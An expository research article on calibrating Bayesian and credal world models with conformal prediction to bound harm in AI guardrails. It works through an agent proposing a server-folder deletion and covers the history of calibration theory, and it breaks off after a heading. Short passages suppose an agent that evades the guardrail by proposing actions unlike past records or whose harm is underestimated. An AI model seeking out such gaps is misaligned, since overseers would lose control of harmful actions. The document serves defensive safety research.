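# Conformal calibration of Bayesian and credal world models for bounding harm

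## World models, harm bounds and conformal prediction

A world model gives probabilities for the outcomes of an action in a given situation. AI safety researchers hope to use such models to build guardrails, which are checks that reject a proposed action when its estimated harm is too high. A guardrail works best with a harm bound, which is a number that the probability of harm cannot exceed under stated conditions.

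Bayesian statistics derives such a number from the world model, so its accuracy depends on the model's. Conformal prediction instead measures how far a model's predictions missed in past cases and widens the next prediction accordingly. This gives a known error rate even for a bad model, provided that future cases resemble past ones in a precise sense. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the method between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022). Combining the two approaches might give a guardrail that uses everything a world model has learnt and still keeps its error rate when the model is wrong.

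### A guardrail with three hypotheses

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old files to free space. The company counts a deletion as harmful if staff need more than eight hours to repair the damage. Before the command runs, a guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm and block the command if that probability exceeds a limit.

The world model holds three hypotheses about the folder. If it contains stale copies, the probability of harm is 0.001. If a monthly report draws on it, the probability is 0.01. If a live service occasionally reads it, the probability is 0.2.

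The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Here it is one third for each. The access log then shows that nobody opened the folder in the past two weeks. The probability of this under each hypothesis, called the likelihood, is 0.90 for stale copies, 0.45 for the monthly report and 0.15 for the live service. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the evidence, which is 0.6 for stale copies, 0.3 for the report and 0.1 for the service.

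To get one harm probability out of this, a Bayesian averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior. This average is the posterior predictive:

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0236.

About 85% of the total comes from the live service, the least probable of the three. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. If the model had used only the best-supported explanation, it would have given 0.001, and the guardrail would have allowed the deletion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) bases much of its case for Bayesian methods on this difference. The paper describes Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero for an AI that has no goals of its own and approximates a Bayesian posterior about the world. It argues that ordinary training can produce a model that assigns all its probability to one of several explanations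 that fit the data equally well, which is dangerous if another of them predicts harm.

### Keeping every candidate: credal sets

The guardrail's decision depends on the choice of equal priors. With priors of 0.8 for stale copies, 0.15 for the report and 0.05 for the service, the same log entry lowers the posterior predictive to about 0.0036, and the guardrail now allows the deletion.

A credal set avoids this choice. It is a set of probability distributions kept as candidates because the evidence does not single one out. The highest probability that any member gives to an event is the event's upper probability, and the lowest is its lower probability; *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) writes them as a supremum and an infimum over the set. For the folder, the upper and lower probabilities of harm are 0.2 and 0.001. Many authors also require a credal set to be closed and convex, so that every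 mixture of two members is itself a member. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) points out that any set of distributions, convex or not, yields upper and lower values. Adding the mixtures changes neither value for the folder, because the probability a mixture gives to harm always lies between the lowest and highest given by the distributions in it.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the appeal of using the maximum harm probability by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A vote can go wrong because that member may be in the minority, but the highest harm probability given by any member cannot be below the correct one.

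But if the credal set includes even one far-fetched hypothesis on which every deletion ends in disaster, the agent faces an upper probability of harm of 1 for every deletion it proposes. A credal guardrail therefore needs a rule for which hypotheses to include. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses relative likelihood, a hypothesis's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood among the available hypotheses. In the folder case, this gives 1 for stale copies, 0.5 for the report and about 0.17 for the live service. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps all three hypotheses, while a cutoff of 0.4 drops the live service and lowers the upper probability from 0.2 to 0.01.

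| What the guardrail uses | Harm probability | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable hypothesis | 0.001 | allow | allow |
| Posterior predictive, equal priors | 0.0236 | block | allow |
| Upper probability, cutoff 0.4 | 0.01 | allow | allow |
| Upper probability, cutoff 0.1 | 0.2 | block | block |

### When no hypothesis is right

Suppose that the folder holds the only copy of some encryption keys, and that deleting it does harm with probability 0.5. None of the three hypotheses describes this. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is the process that produced the data. Any weighted average of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2 is at most 0.2, and so is their maximum, so neither the Bayesian nor the credal calculation can give a probability above 0.2, well below the true value of 0.5.

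The harm bounds that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove require the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. If the true theory is outside the set being considered, more data need not help. They note that the posterior can still settle, but on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, meaning those whose log probability for what happens falls least short of the true theory's, on average over all the data. If folders with encryption keys make up one observation in ten thousand, a hypothesis can do well on the other 9,999 and receive nearly all the posterior weight, yet be badly wrong about the one deletion that matters, and the posterior will look confident because it has concentrated on that hypothesis.

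One way to make misspecification less likely, in principle, is to use a set of hypotheses so large that it probably contains the truth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* takes this approach by putting no limit on the length of a theory. It gives each theory a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. In practice, though, a neural network has to approximate the posterior over that set, and the paper leaves open which language the theories should use.

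### Correct, calibrated, covering

People use "reliable probability" for at least three different things, and a harm bound can have one of them without the others.

A harm probability can be correct for this action: 0.5 for the folder with the keys. A guardrail would ideally have this.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of any single one. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, the event happens in 1% of the cases to which the model gives probability 0.01. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deletions can do no harm and each of the other 100 does harm with probability 0.1. The expected number of harmful deletions is ten, or 1%, so a model that reports 0.01 for every deletion is perfectly calibrated. But each of its predictions is wrong, since 0.01 is too high for the 900 harmless deletions and ten times too low for the other 100.

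A prediction set is a list or range of values meant to include the actual outcome, and a method has 90% coverage if its sets include it in 90% of cases. High coverage can mean very little when harm is rare. A method that predicts "no harm" for all 1,000 deletions has an expected coverage of 99%, but it misses every harmful one. Coverage is more informative when the outcome has degrees, such as hours of repair work, because the set can then be a range with an upper bound.

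*The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) compares the probabilities attached to Bayesian and conformal intervals. A 90% Bayesian prediction interval contains 90% of the model's posterior predictive distribution, given the data already seen. The frequentist guarantee of conformal prediction is about how often the interval contains the new case over repeated draws of both the data and the new case from the real process, whatever that process is. If the model is wrong, the Bayesian interval's coverage over those draws can differ from 90%.

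### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides the frequentist kind. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, keeps the model fixed and uses a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. The user chooses an error rate α and then proceeds as follows.

1. Train the model on other data and freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. Higher is stranger.
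3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using the outcome that really occurred, and sort the scores.
4. Take as threshold the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new case, output every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

In the server example, the company has records of 99 earlier deletions. For each, the world model predicted the hours of repair work, and staff later recorded the actual hours. The score is actual hours minus predicted hours. With α at 10%, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 3 hours and the model predicts 1.5 hours for the new deletion, the prediction set is every loss up to 4.5 hours. The 4.5-hour limit is below the eight-hour mark, so the guardrail lets the command run.

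### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the example of two binary variables that equal (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. If the first variable is 0, the second is probably 1, but swapping the two doesn't change their joint distribution.

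Since the model is frozen, each score is the same fixed function applied to one case. If the 100 cases (99 old deletions and the new one) are exchangeable, so are their scores. The new score is the one that the real outcome will produce, so it is not yet known.

If there are no ties and all 100 scores are ranked from smallest to largest, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. The prediction set contains the real outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores lie below the new score, which puts it in one of the first 90 places. So the set contains the real outcome with probability 90/100.

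With n calibration cases, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. Rounding adds less than 1/(n + 1), so without ties the coverage is only slightly higher than the user asked for. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The "+ 1" counts the new case, and it matters when data are few. With ten calibration scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the tenth smallest score, because the ninth would give only 9/11, or about 82%. With eight scores, the threshold would be the ninth smallest, which does not exist, so it is set to infinity and the set contains every possible outcome. A finite threshold requires n + 1 to be at least 1/α, which is a hard constraint on bounding rare and serious harm. The minimum is 9 cases for an error rate of 10%, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million.

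This guarantee is called marginal coverage. The rate holds on average over all cases, but it doesn't bound the chance of error for this particular deletion. The average is also over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the coverage obtained from one calibration set follows a beta distribution around the target. With 99 independent calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 3 percentage points.

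The company's guardrail allows a deletion only if the upper end of its prediction set is eight hours or less, so if a deletion runs and causes a loss of more than eight hours, the loss must have exceeded that upper end. The probability that a proposed deletion both runs and does harm is therefore at most 10%. This limit applies to all proposals, including those the guardrail blocks. If the guardrail allows only one proposal in five, up to half of the deletions that run could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

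### Refitting for every candidate: full conformal prediction

Splitting the data is wasteful because the model is not fitted to the calibration cases. Full conformal prediction, the older form, uses all cases for both fitting and calibration. For each candidate outcome of the new case, say a loss of two hours, it adds the new case to the data with that outcome, refits the model, and computes the scores of all cases under the refitted model. The candidate stays in the prediction set if the new case's score is not too high among the others, by the same rank rule. The fitting procedure must not depend on the order of the cases. When the candidate is the true outcome, the model has then treated all n + 1 cases alike, so their scores are exchangeable and the rank argument still holds. The proof does not use the fits with false candidates, but they take computing time. Losses from 0 to 100 hours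 in half-hour steps require 201 refits for a single deletion. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the score does not depend on the data at hand, so one fit is enough for all candidates. For a Bayesian model, refitting means computing a new posterior for each candidate, and Deliu and Liseo describe a version that scores outcomes by the posterior predictive. Its coverage holds for any working model and prior.

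### A wrong model and a changed world

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. If the company's world model were replaced by one that predicts zero hours for every deletion, the score would be the real loss, and the 90th smallest might be 20 hours. Each prediction set would then run up to 20 hours and still contain the truth 90% of the time, but the guardrail would block everything. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with scores that are random noise, which produce random sets of outcomes just large enough to reach the stated rate. A good model still matters because it makes the sets smaller and the guardrail more useful.

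Without exchangeability, however, coverage can fall far below the chosen level. Suppose the company moves its backups to a cheaper provider, and every repair now takes ten times as long. If all new losses exceed the upper ends computed from the 99 old scores, coverage at the 10% setting is zero instead of 90%. Lowering α to 1% raises the threshold only to the largest old score, which may still be far too low. Below 1%, the threshold becomes infinite, and the sets contain the truth only because they exclude nothing. The agent can also break exchangeability, for instance by learning to propose deletions unlike those in the records. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. That record is good evidence about the car until human drivers get used to such cars and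 begin to drive more aggressively around them.

### Where safety proposals need a harm bound

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to name a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Each approach has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable; for the servers it might be "at most a 5% probability of more than eight hours' repair work". A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, engineers could verify that the agent never issues a certain command, but not that its commands do no harm. A verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

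The safety guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They answer that the world model should include its own uncertainty, both Bayesian and Knightian, the latter being uncertainty for which no single probability is justified. For people's behaviour, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.905.

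The calculation takes ε as given. A conformal procedure placed around an existing model (a conformal wrapper) could estimate such an error rate from recorded outcomes. Multiplying the per-step probabilities assumes that the limit holds with probability at least 1 − ε at each step whatever happened earlier, which marginal coverage does not guarantee. Adding the error probabilities requires only marginal coverage, and gives a probability of at least 0.9 that the limit holds at every step.

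Scientist AI has a similar gap. Its guardrail blocks an answer or action when the estimated probability of harm passes a threshold. In the latest version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), with the log-odds of harm from giving no answer. The paper's safety argument concerns hidden goals arising in the predictor. It holds relative to the Bayesian posterior, which the paper acknowledges can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise notes that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. The guardrail would therefore allow the deletion if its predictor was honest but did not account for encryption keys.

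A conformal wrapper would compare the posterior's harm estimates with observed outcomes and adjust the threshold until the error rate met its target, whether or not the true hypothesis was in the set. It needs records of comparable actions and their results, and the next action must be exchangeable with those in the records. Dalrymple and colleagues are sceptical of assurances that depend on test cases resembling deployment. They argue that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and that a safety case should assume from the start that the distribution will shift.

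## Calibrated Bayes and the first conformal wrappers, 1982 to 2014

Statisticians were checking Bayesian probabilities against frequencies before conformal prediction existed. A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability each evening that it will rain the next day. The forecaster is coherent, meaning all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution over all possible outcomes, conditioned on what has happened so far. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated, and he thought this was a problem for the theory of coherence.

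### Dawid's theorem

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day. Someone picks a test set of days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the evening before. The rule might select every day, days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow rain. If it keeps selecting days forever, then under the forecaster's own distribution, the difference between the share of rainy days in the test set and the average forecast on those days converges to zero with probability one.

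In the proof, the error Y − q on each selected day has mean zero under the forecaster's distribution, whatever happened before, because q is that distribution's probability of rain. Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds the results. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. The running sum is therefore a martingale with bounded variance, so it converges with probability one. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

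The theorem also covers intervals. A forecaster who gives a 75% credible interval for each day's highest temperature is certain that, in the long run, 75% of the intervals will contain that day's high.

Dawid's theorem says that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated, but the forecaster can still be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and so, by the theorem, certain of being calibrated, but their forecasts will probably fail within days.

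A coherent forecaster cannot correct for a bad record, even when doing so would be sensible. Suppose 80 of the last 100 temperatures were above the forecaster's medians. Under the forecaster's distribution, these events are independent coin flips, so the probability of 80 or more was below one in a billion. Independence also means that the record carries no information about whether tomorrow's temperature will be above its median, so raising that median in response would be incoherent.

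Dawid would not accept this. He favoured a version of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen. Coherence breaks that rule because it gives probability zero to miscalibration, which does happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own distribution as they would treat an external forecasting system, and modify or replace it when outcomes show it to be miscalibrated. He saw no dilemma for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because nobody regarded the program as infallible. A guardrail's world model is also a constructed system, so its engineers can correct its outputs from a record of outcomes without contradicting their own beliefs. Dawid had no guarantee that the corrected forecasts would do any better. Conformal prediction later provided one for a particular kind of correction,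 under exchangeability.

The theorem also assumes feedback on past outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent assessor who knows the outcomes of all previous events always expects to be calibrated. Without this knowledge, the assessor expects to be calibrated only under further conditions. A guardrail lacks this knowledge for the actions it blocks, because it never observes what they would have caused.

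### When the forecasts really are calibrated

Dawid gave one case in which the forecaster's confidence is justified. If the true process is among the hypotheses, the prior excludes none of them, and the data can identify the right one, then under mild conditions the posterior converges to the truth and the forecasts actually become calibrated.

He also showed how easily a wrong model can pass a simple test. Suppose a forecaster assumes that days are independent, with the same unknown chance of rain, and puts a uniform prior on that chance. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If each day in fact repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.8, half of all days are rainy in the long run. The forecasts approach 0.5 and look calibrated, even though it rains on 80% of the days that follow a rainy day.

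Testing calibration on many subsequences is much more demanding. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two forecast sequences that both meet a strict calibration criterion must agree in the long run, although the values they agree on depend on the information used to make the forecasts.

### Oakes's objection

Dawid had left open whether some prior could take its own track record into account and stay calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none could, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the chance of rain is x + 1/2, and if it is higher, the chance is 1 − x. So it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. No value of x equals the chance of rain it produces, so the forecaster is wrong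 at every level.

Gordon Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, described an even simpler adversary, who makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. He also proved that for any forecasting system, the sequences on which it stays calibrated form a "meagre" set, meaning one that is negligible in the topological sense. Dawid had answered an earlier result of this kind by noting that every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the troublesome sequences probability zero. Belot was not reassured, because the dispute is about whether that certainty is justified. He did grant that limits over infinite sequences are remote from a working statistician's problems, and that some forecasters who randomise can win variants of the game against the adversary.

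Any guarantee of calibration therefore depends on some assumption about the world. Bayesians assume that the truth is among their hypotheses, and conformal prediction assumes exchangeability. Nature in Oakes's argument violates both assumptions, and so might an AI agent that searches for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

### Build as a Bayesian, check by frequency

Donald Rubin and others turned Dawid's attitude to constructed systems into a general working method. In *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984), Rubin wanted statisticians to be "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". He valued frequency calculations because they can show empirically that a Bayesian statement is wrong, and he objected to the idea that a Bayesian's job is only to settle on one model and apply Bayes' theorem.

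In *Calibrated Bayes*, Roderick Little (2006) proposed drawing conclusions from the posterior but using frequentist methods to choose and criticise the model. He thought Bayesian methods were strong for inference under an assumed model, because they prescribe one answer for each model and prior, but weak for assessing whether the model is any good. He thought the reverse was true of frequentist methods.

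George Box had described one way of doing this in 1980. A Bayesian model M gives a joint distribution for the data Y and the unknown parameters θ, and this splits into two factors:

p(Y, θ | M) = p(Y | M) × p(θ | Y, M).

The second factor is the posterior, which is used for inference. The first is the probability the model gave the data before anyone saw them, and the model is suspect if this is much lower than for the datasets it would usually produce. Box's check depends heavily on the prior, even where the prior hardly affects the posterior. Rubin's alternative, the posterior predictive check, simulates new datasets from the fitted model to see whether the real one would be unusual among them. Little tried it on seven measurements with a sample variance of 1, under a model whose standard deviation had to be at least 1.5. About 6.5% of simulated datasets had a variance that low, so he kept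 the model. Critics object that the check uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it.

Little acknowledged that such checks can miss a lot. He cited a survey-sampling example in which Hansen, Madow and Tepping simulated a stratified population, sampled some strata more heavily than others, and estimated the population mean with a model that ignored the strata. The model looked plausible in their diagnostic plots, but its estimate was seriously biased. In a large sample, ignoring even slight differences between strata can bias the estimate enough to ruin the intervals' coverage.

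Rubin and Dawid both kept to this position in later work. In *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (2019), Rubin recommends Bayesian methods for creating procedures and frequentist methods for evaluating them. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), Dawid combined personal Bayesian probability with Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable.

### What a posterior does when the truth is missing

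A misspecified posterior tends to settle on the hypotheses nearest to the truth in relative entropy, and a short formula shows how firmly it does so. Write D(p‖h) for the relative entropy between the true distribution p and a hypothesis h, which is the average of log(p/h) over outcomes drawn from p. After n independent observations, the posterior odds of one hypothesis h₁ against another h₂ are typically around

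prior odds × exp(n × [D(p‖h₂) − D(p‖h₁)]).

The exponent grows with n, so a small difference in relative entropy is enough to drive the odds towards infinity eventually. This happens even if both hypotheses are far from the truth, because only the difference between their relative entropies matters.

Suppose a world model represents the repair times with a normal distribution that has an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1 hour, while the true standard deviation is 2 hours. The relative entropy for a hypothesis whose mean is off by d hours is 0.807 + d²/2. The second term is zero at the correct mean, so the posterior concentrates there. After 100 observations, the typical odds in favor of the correct mean over one that is off by half an hour are about e^12.5, or 270,000 to 1. The first term comes from the wrong standard deviation, and more data cannot reduce it because every hypothesis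 uses that same standard deviation.

The model's 90% prediction interval extends 1.645 hours either side of its centre, which is only 0.82 true standard deviations. A normal variable falls that close to its mean about 59% of the time, so that is the interval's actual coverage. With a flat prior on the mean, coverage is the same after ten observations as after ten million, because the model's uncertainty about the mean is also too small by a factor of two.

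Harm bounds depend more on the tails of the distribution than on the middle, and the same error does far more damage in the tails. The table assumes that the model already has the right mean.

| Model's probability that repairs exceed a limit | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 61 |
| 0.0001% | 0.87% | 8,700 |

Misspecification can also make a model's intervals too wide. If the true standard deviation were half an hour, the 90% interval would contain the true value 99.9% of the time, and a guardrail using that interval would block many harmless actions.

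A calibrated Bayesian would easily catch this mistake. Under the model, the sample variance of 100 repair times should be within a few tenths of 1, but it would come out near 4. The Bayesian would then fit a model with a free standard deviation. A conformal wrapper corrects the coverage without identifying what is wrong with the model. The 90% quantile of the model's past absolute errors is about 3.29 hours here, and using that instead of 1.645 brings the coverage to 90%.

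### The comparison of 2001

Vovk and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, compared the two approaches in a set of experiments. *The typicalness framework* (Melluish, Saunders and colleagues, 2001) takes its title from an early name for conformal prediction and calls the nonconformity score "strangeness". The main test used ridge regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs and keeps the weights close to zero with a penalty whose strength is set by the ridge factor, a. Ridge regression gives exactly the Bayesian posterior mean if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/a, so using the wrong ridge factor is equivalent to using the wrong prior.

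They generated artificial data with five inputs, each uniform between −10 and 10. They drew the true weights from the prior with a = 1 and added noise of standard deviation 1. They did ten runs, each with 100 training and 100 test points. Then they computed Bayesian and conformal regions using a = 1, 1,000 and 10,000.

With a = 1, the Bayesian regions had the stated coverage. With a = 10,000, the 90% regions contained only about 15% of the outcomes, although they were almost as narrow as before. A rough calculation shows why. A hundred training points contribute roughly 3,300 per input, against a penalty of 10,000, so the fit pulls each weight about three quarters of the way to zero. Predictions then typically miss by about 10 units. But the model's noise standard deviation is still 1 and its posterior for the weights is tight, so its 90% region is only about 3.3 units wide.

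The conformal regions used the same regression and bad ridge factors, but their coverage was almost exactly right at every confidence level. They became much wider as a increased, which is appropriate when the model predicts badly.

This was full conformal prediction, which normally requires refitting the model for every candidate outcome. Melluish and colleagues could avoid the refits because in ridge regression each case's residual is a linear function of the candidate outcome. Whether a case is stranger than the new one can therefore change at no more than two values of the candidate. They only had to compute those values, sort them, and check each interval between them once.

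On real data about the fuel consumption of cars, the Bayesian method's regions were too narrow and missed the true value too often. On Boston house prices, they were much wider than necessary. The conformal regions were valid on both datasets, and were wider than the Bayesian ones for the cars and narrower for the houses. In classification, the Bayesian method was again valid under the right prior and overconfident under a wrong one. It was also overconfident on a dataset of heart patients.

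The experiments are a fair test of a Bayesian who never rechecks the model, but Rubin or Little would soon have changed a ridge factor of 10,000. The Bayesian model also fixed the noise level at 1, which may explain part of the trouble on the real data. The obvious repair there is to make the noise level a free parameter. Melluish and colleagues anticipated the general objection that Bayesian predictions are optimal when the prior is correct. They agreed, but replied that the stated confidence is right only if the prior is. They added that averaging over several models can help, but it requires trusting a combination of priors instead of a single one.

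### From "de-Bayesing" to Frasian inference

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer took up the idea in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, under the name "de-Bayesing". In de-Bayesing, a statistician keeps the Bayesian model as a source of scores but drops the claim that its probabilities are true. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, trace the use of the posterior predictive density as the score back to this book and to Larry Wasserman.

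Wasserman's contribution came out of a dispute. The statistician Donald Fraser argued in 2011 that calling a number a probability is misrepresentation if it can fail to match a frequency. Christian Robert replied in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011) that the disagreement over intervals is usually quite limited, with Bayesian and frequentist coverage differing by amounts between the orders of 1/√n and 1/n. The expansions that give these orders assume that the data come from the model.

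Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, sided with Fraser and pointed to models with very many parameters, where Bayesian and frequentist intervals can differ drastically. A common Bayesian method for estimating an entire distribution curve puts a Dirichlet process prior on it. In general, the resulting posterior band has worst-case coverage of zero, whereas a simple frequentist band reaches its stated level for every possible curve. In a missing-data problem due to Robins and Ritov, the frequentist interval shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but a Bayesian region with correct coverage can shrink no faster than a logarithmic rate.

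For prediction, Wasserman's remedy was full conformal prediction with the posterior predictive density as the score. This method tests each candidate value z by refitting the model with z included. The p-value for the hypothesis that the next observation is z is the share of the n + 1 values whose density under the refitted model is no higher than the density at z. The prediction region contains every z whose p-value is at least α. Wasserman said that validity is guaranteed and only efficiency is in question. He called such hybrids "Frasian", after Fraser and as a blend of "frequentist" and "Bayesian".

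The formula printed in his paper mistakenly sums over only the n old observations, leaving out z itself. Deliu and Liseo give the corrected sum. The error matters in his own illustration, which has two observations and a target of 95%. Under the printed formula, the region excludes z whenever its density is the lowest of the three. This happens to the true value one time in three, so the coverage is 67%. With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3, so the region is the whole line. The purely Bayesian region in the same illustration also falls short of the target, covering about 70% when its prior is centred at 0 and the true mean is 5.

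Fong and Holmes note that all of this early work was limited to conjugate models, whose posteriors have a simple closed form. Methods for other models came only in the 2020s.

### What the protection costs when the model is right

A conformal wrapper might still be unattractive if it widened intervals that were already good. Evgeny Burnaev and Vovk examined this possibility in 2014 for "conformalized" ridge regression. They assumed that the Bayesian model is correct, with outcomes that equal a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise of known variance. They also assumed that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution with a finite, invertible matrix of second moments. Under these conditions, the gap between corresponding endpoints of the conformal and Bayesian intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

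A simpler case shows where this rate comes from. Suppose the predictions are as good as they can be and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The exact 90% interval then extends 1.645 either side of the prediction. Split conformal prediction estimates this half-width as a quantile of the absolute errors on n calibration cases. The estimate has a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1/n) divided by 0.206, the density of the absolute errors at 1.645. This is 0.145, or 9% of the half-width, for 100 cases and 0.0145, or 0.9%, for 10,000.

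So with plenty of data, conformally wrapping a correct Bayesian model loses very little efficiency. But the result applies to ridge regression with a correct model, and doesn't guarantee short intervals when the model is wrong.

### What coverage says about the case at hand

A coverage rate does not satisfy many Bayesians, because it describes a method over many uses and they want to know what to believe now. In one of Little's examples, seven measurements have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The textbook 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92, and exactly 95% of such intervals contain the true mean over repeated samples. The experimenter then remembers that the true standard deviation is at least 1.5. If it were exactly 1.5, frequentists and Bayesians would both give 1 ± 1.11. The textbook interval is therefore too narrow for these seven measurements, which happened to fall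 close together, even though the method still has 95% coverage. A Bayesian who includes the bound in the prior gets 1 ± 1.45. One referee objected that no sensible frequentist would ignore the bound. Little replied that he knew of no interval that takes proper account of it and has exact 95% coverage.

Frequency calculations can also depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as when the experimenter planned to stop. Suppose someone tosses a coin twelve times and gets three heads. The one-sided p-value for a fair coin is 0.073 if the plan was to toss twelve times, but 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third head. A Bayesian gets the same posterior in both cases. Conformal prediction has a similar ambiguity, because someone has to decide which past cases count as comparable. The company in the server example could calibrate on all its deletions or only on deletions of log folders. Either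 choice can give a valid 90% rate, but the resulting limits for the same folder can differ.

The frequentist reply is that the Bayesian asks the better question, but the model has not been shown to answer it reliably. The 90% Bayesian interval for the repair times was a statement about the case at hand, but its actual coverage was 59%. "Given these data, the probability of harm is 1%" has the right form for a decision about one action, but if the model is false, the number is unsupported. In an earlier comment on a regression problem with 10,000 dimensions, Wasserman (2008) wrote that a pure Bayesian approach "lacking any frequency guarantee would be dangerous".

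Exchangeability is also an assumption about the world, as Bayesians can point out, and somebody has to judge whether it holds. But it is much weaker than the assumptions of a Bayesian model, because it requires only that the order of the cases carry no information. A Bayesian model usually assumes this too, at least for cases with the same inputs, and also assumes much more about the shape of the distribution.

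*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) constructs systems that have either conformal coverage or Blackwell admissibility without the other. A prediction rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under some. One of the paper's examples is a rule that estimates a probability by the observed frequency. After ten deletions without harm, this rule gives a harm probability of 0, even though the next deletion could be harmful. A standard Bayesian rule adds half a harmful case and half a harmless case to the counts and gives 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. Under a logarithmic penalty, the Bayesian rule is better for every true probability strictly between 0 and 1. A conformal wrapper could give valid prediction sets on top of either rule, so valid coverage would not show whether the guardrail was using the worse one.

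## Average coverage and coverage for one particular action, 2012 to 2026

A guardrail checks one action at a time and usually relies on a single calibration set, but the conformal guarantee averages over both calibration sets and the situations a new case might come from. Colombo (2026) writes this average as an integral in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. An unlucky draw of calibration cases becomes less of a problem as the calibration set grows, but coverage in particular situations can remain poor however large the set is.

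### One calibration set

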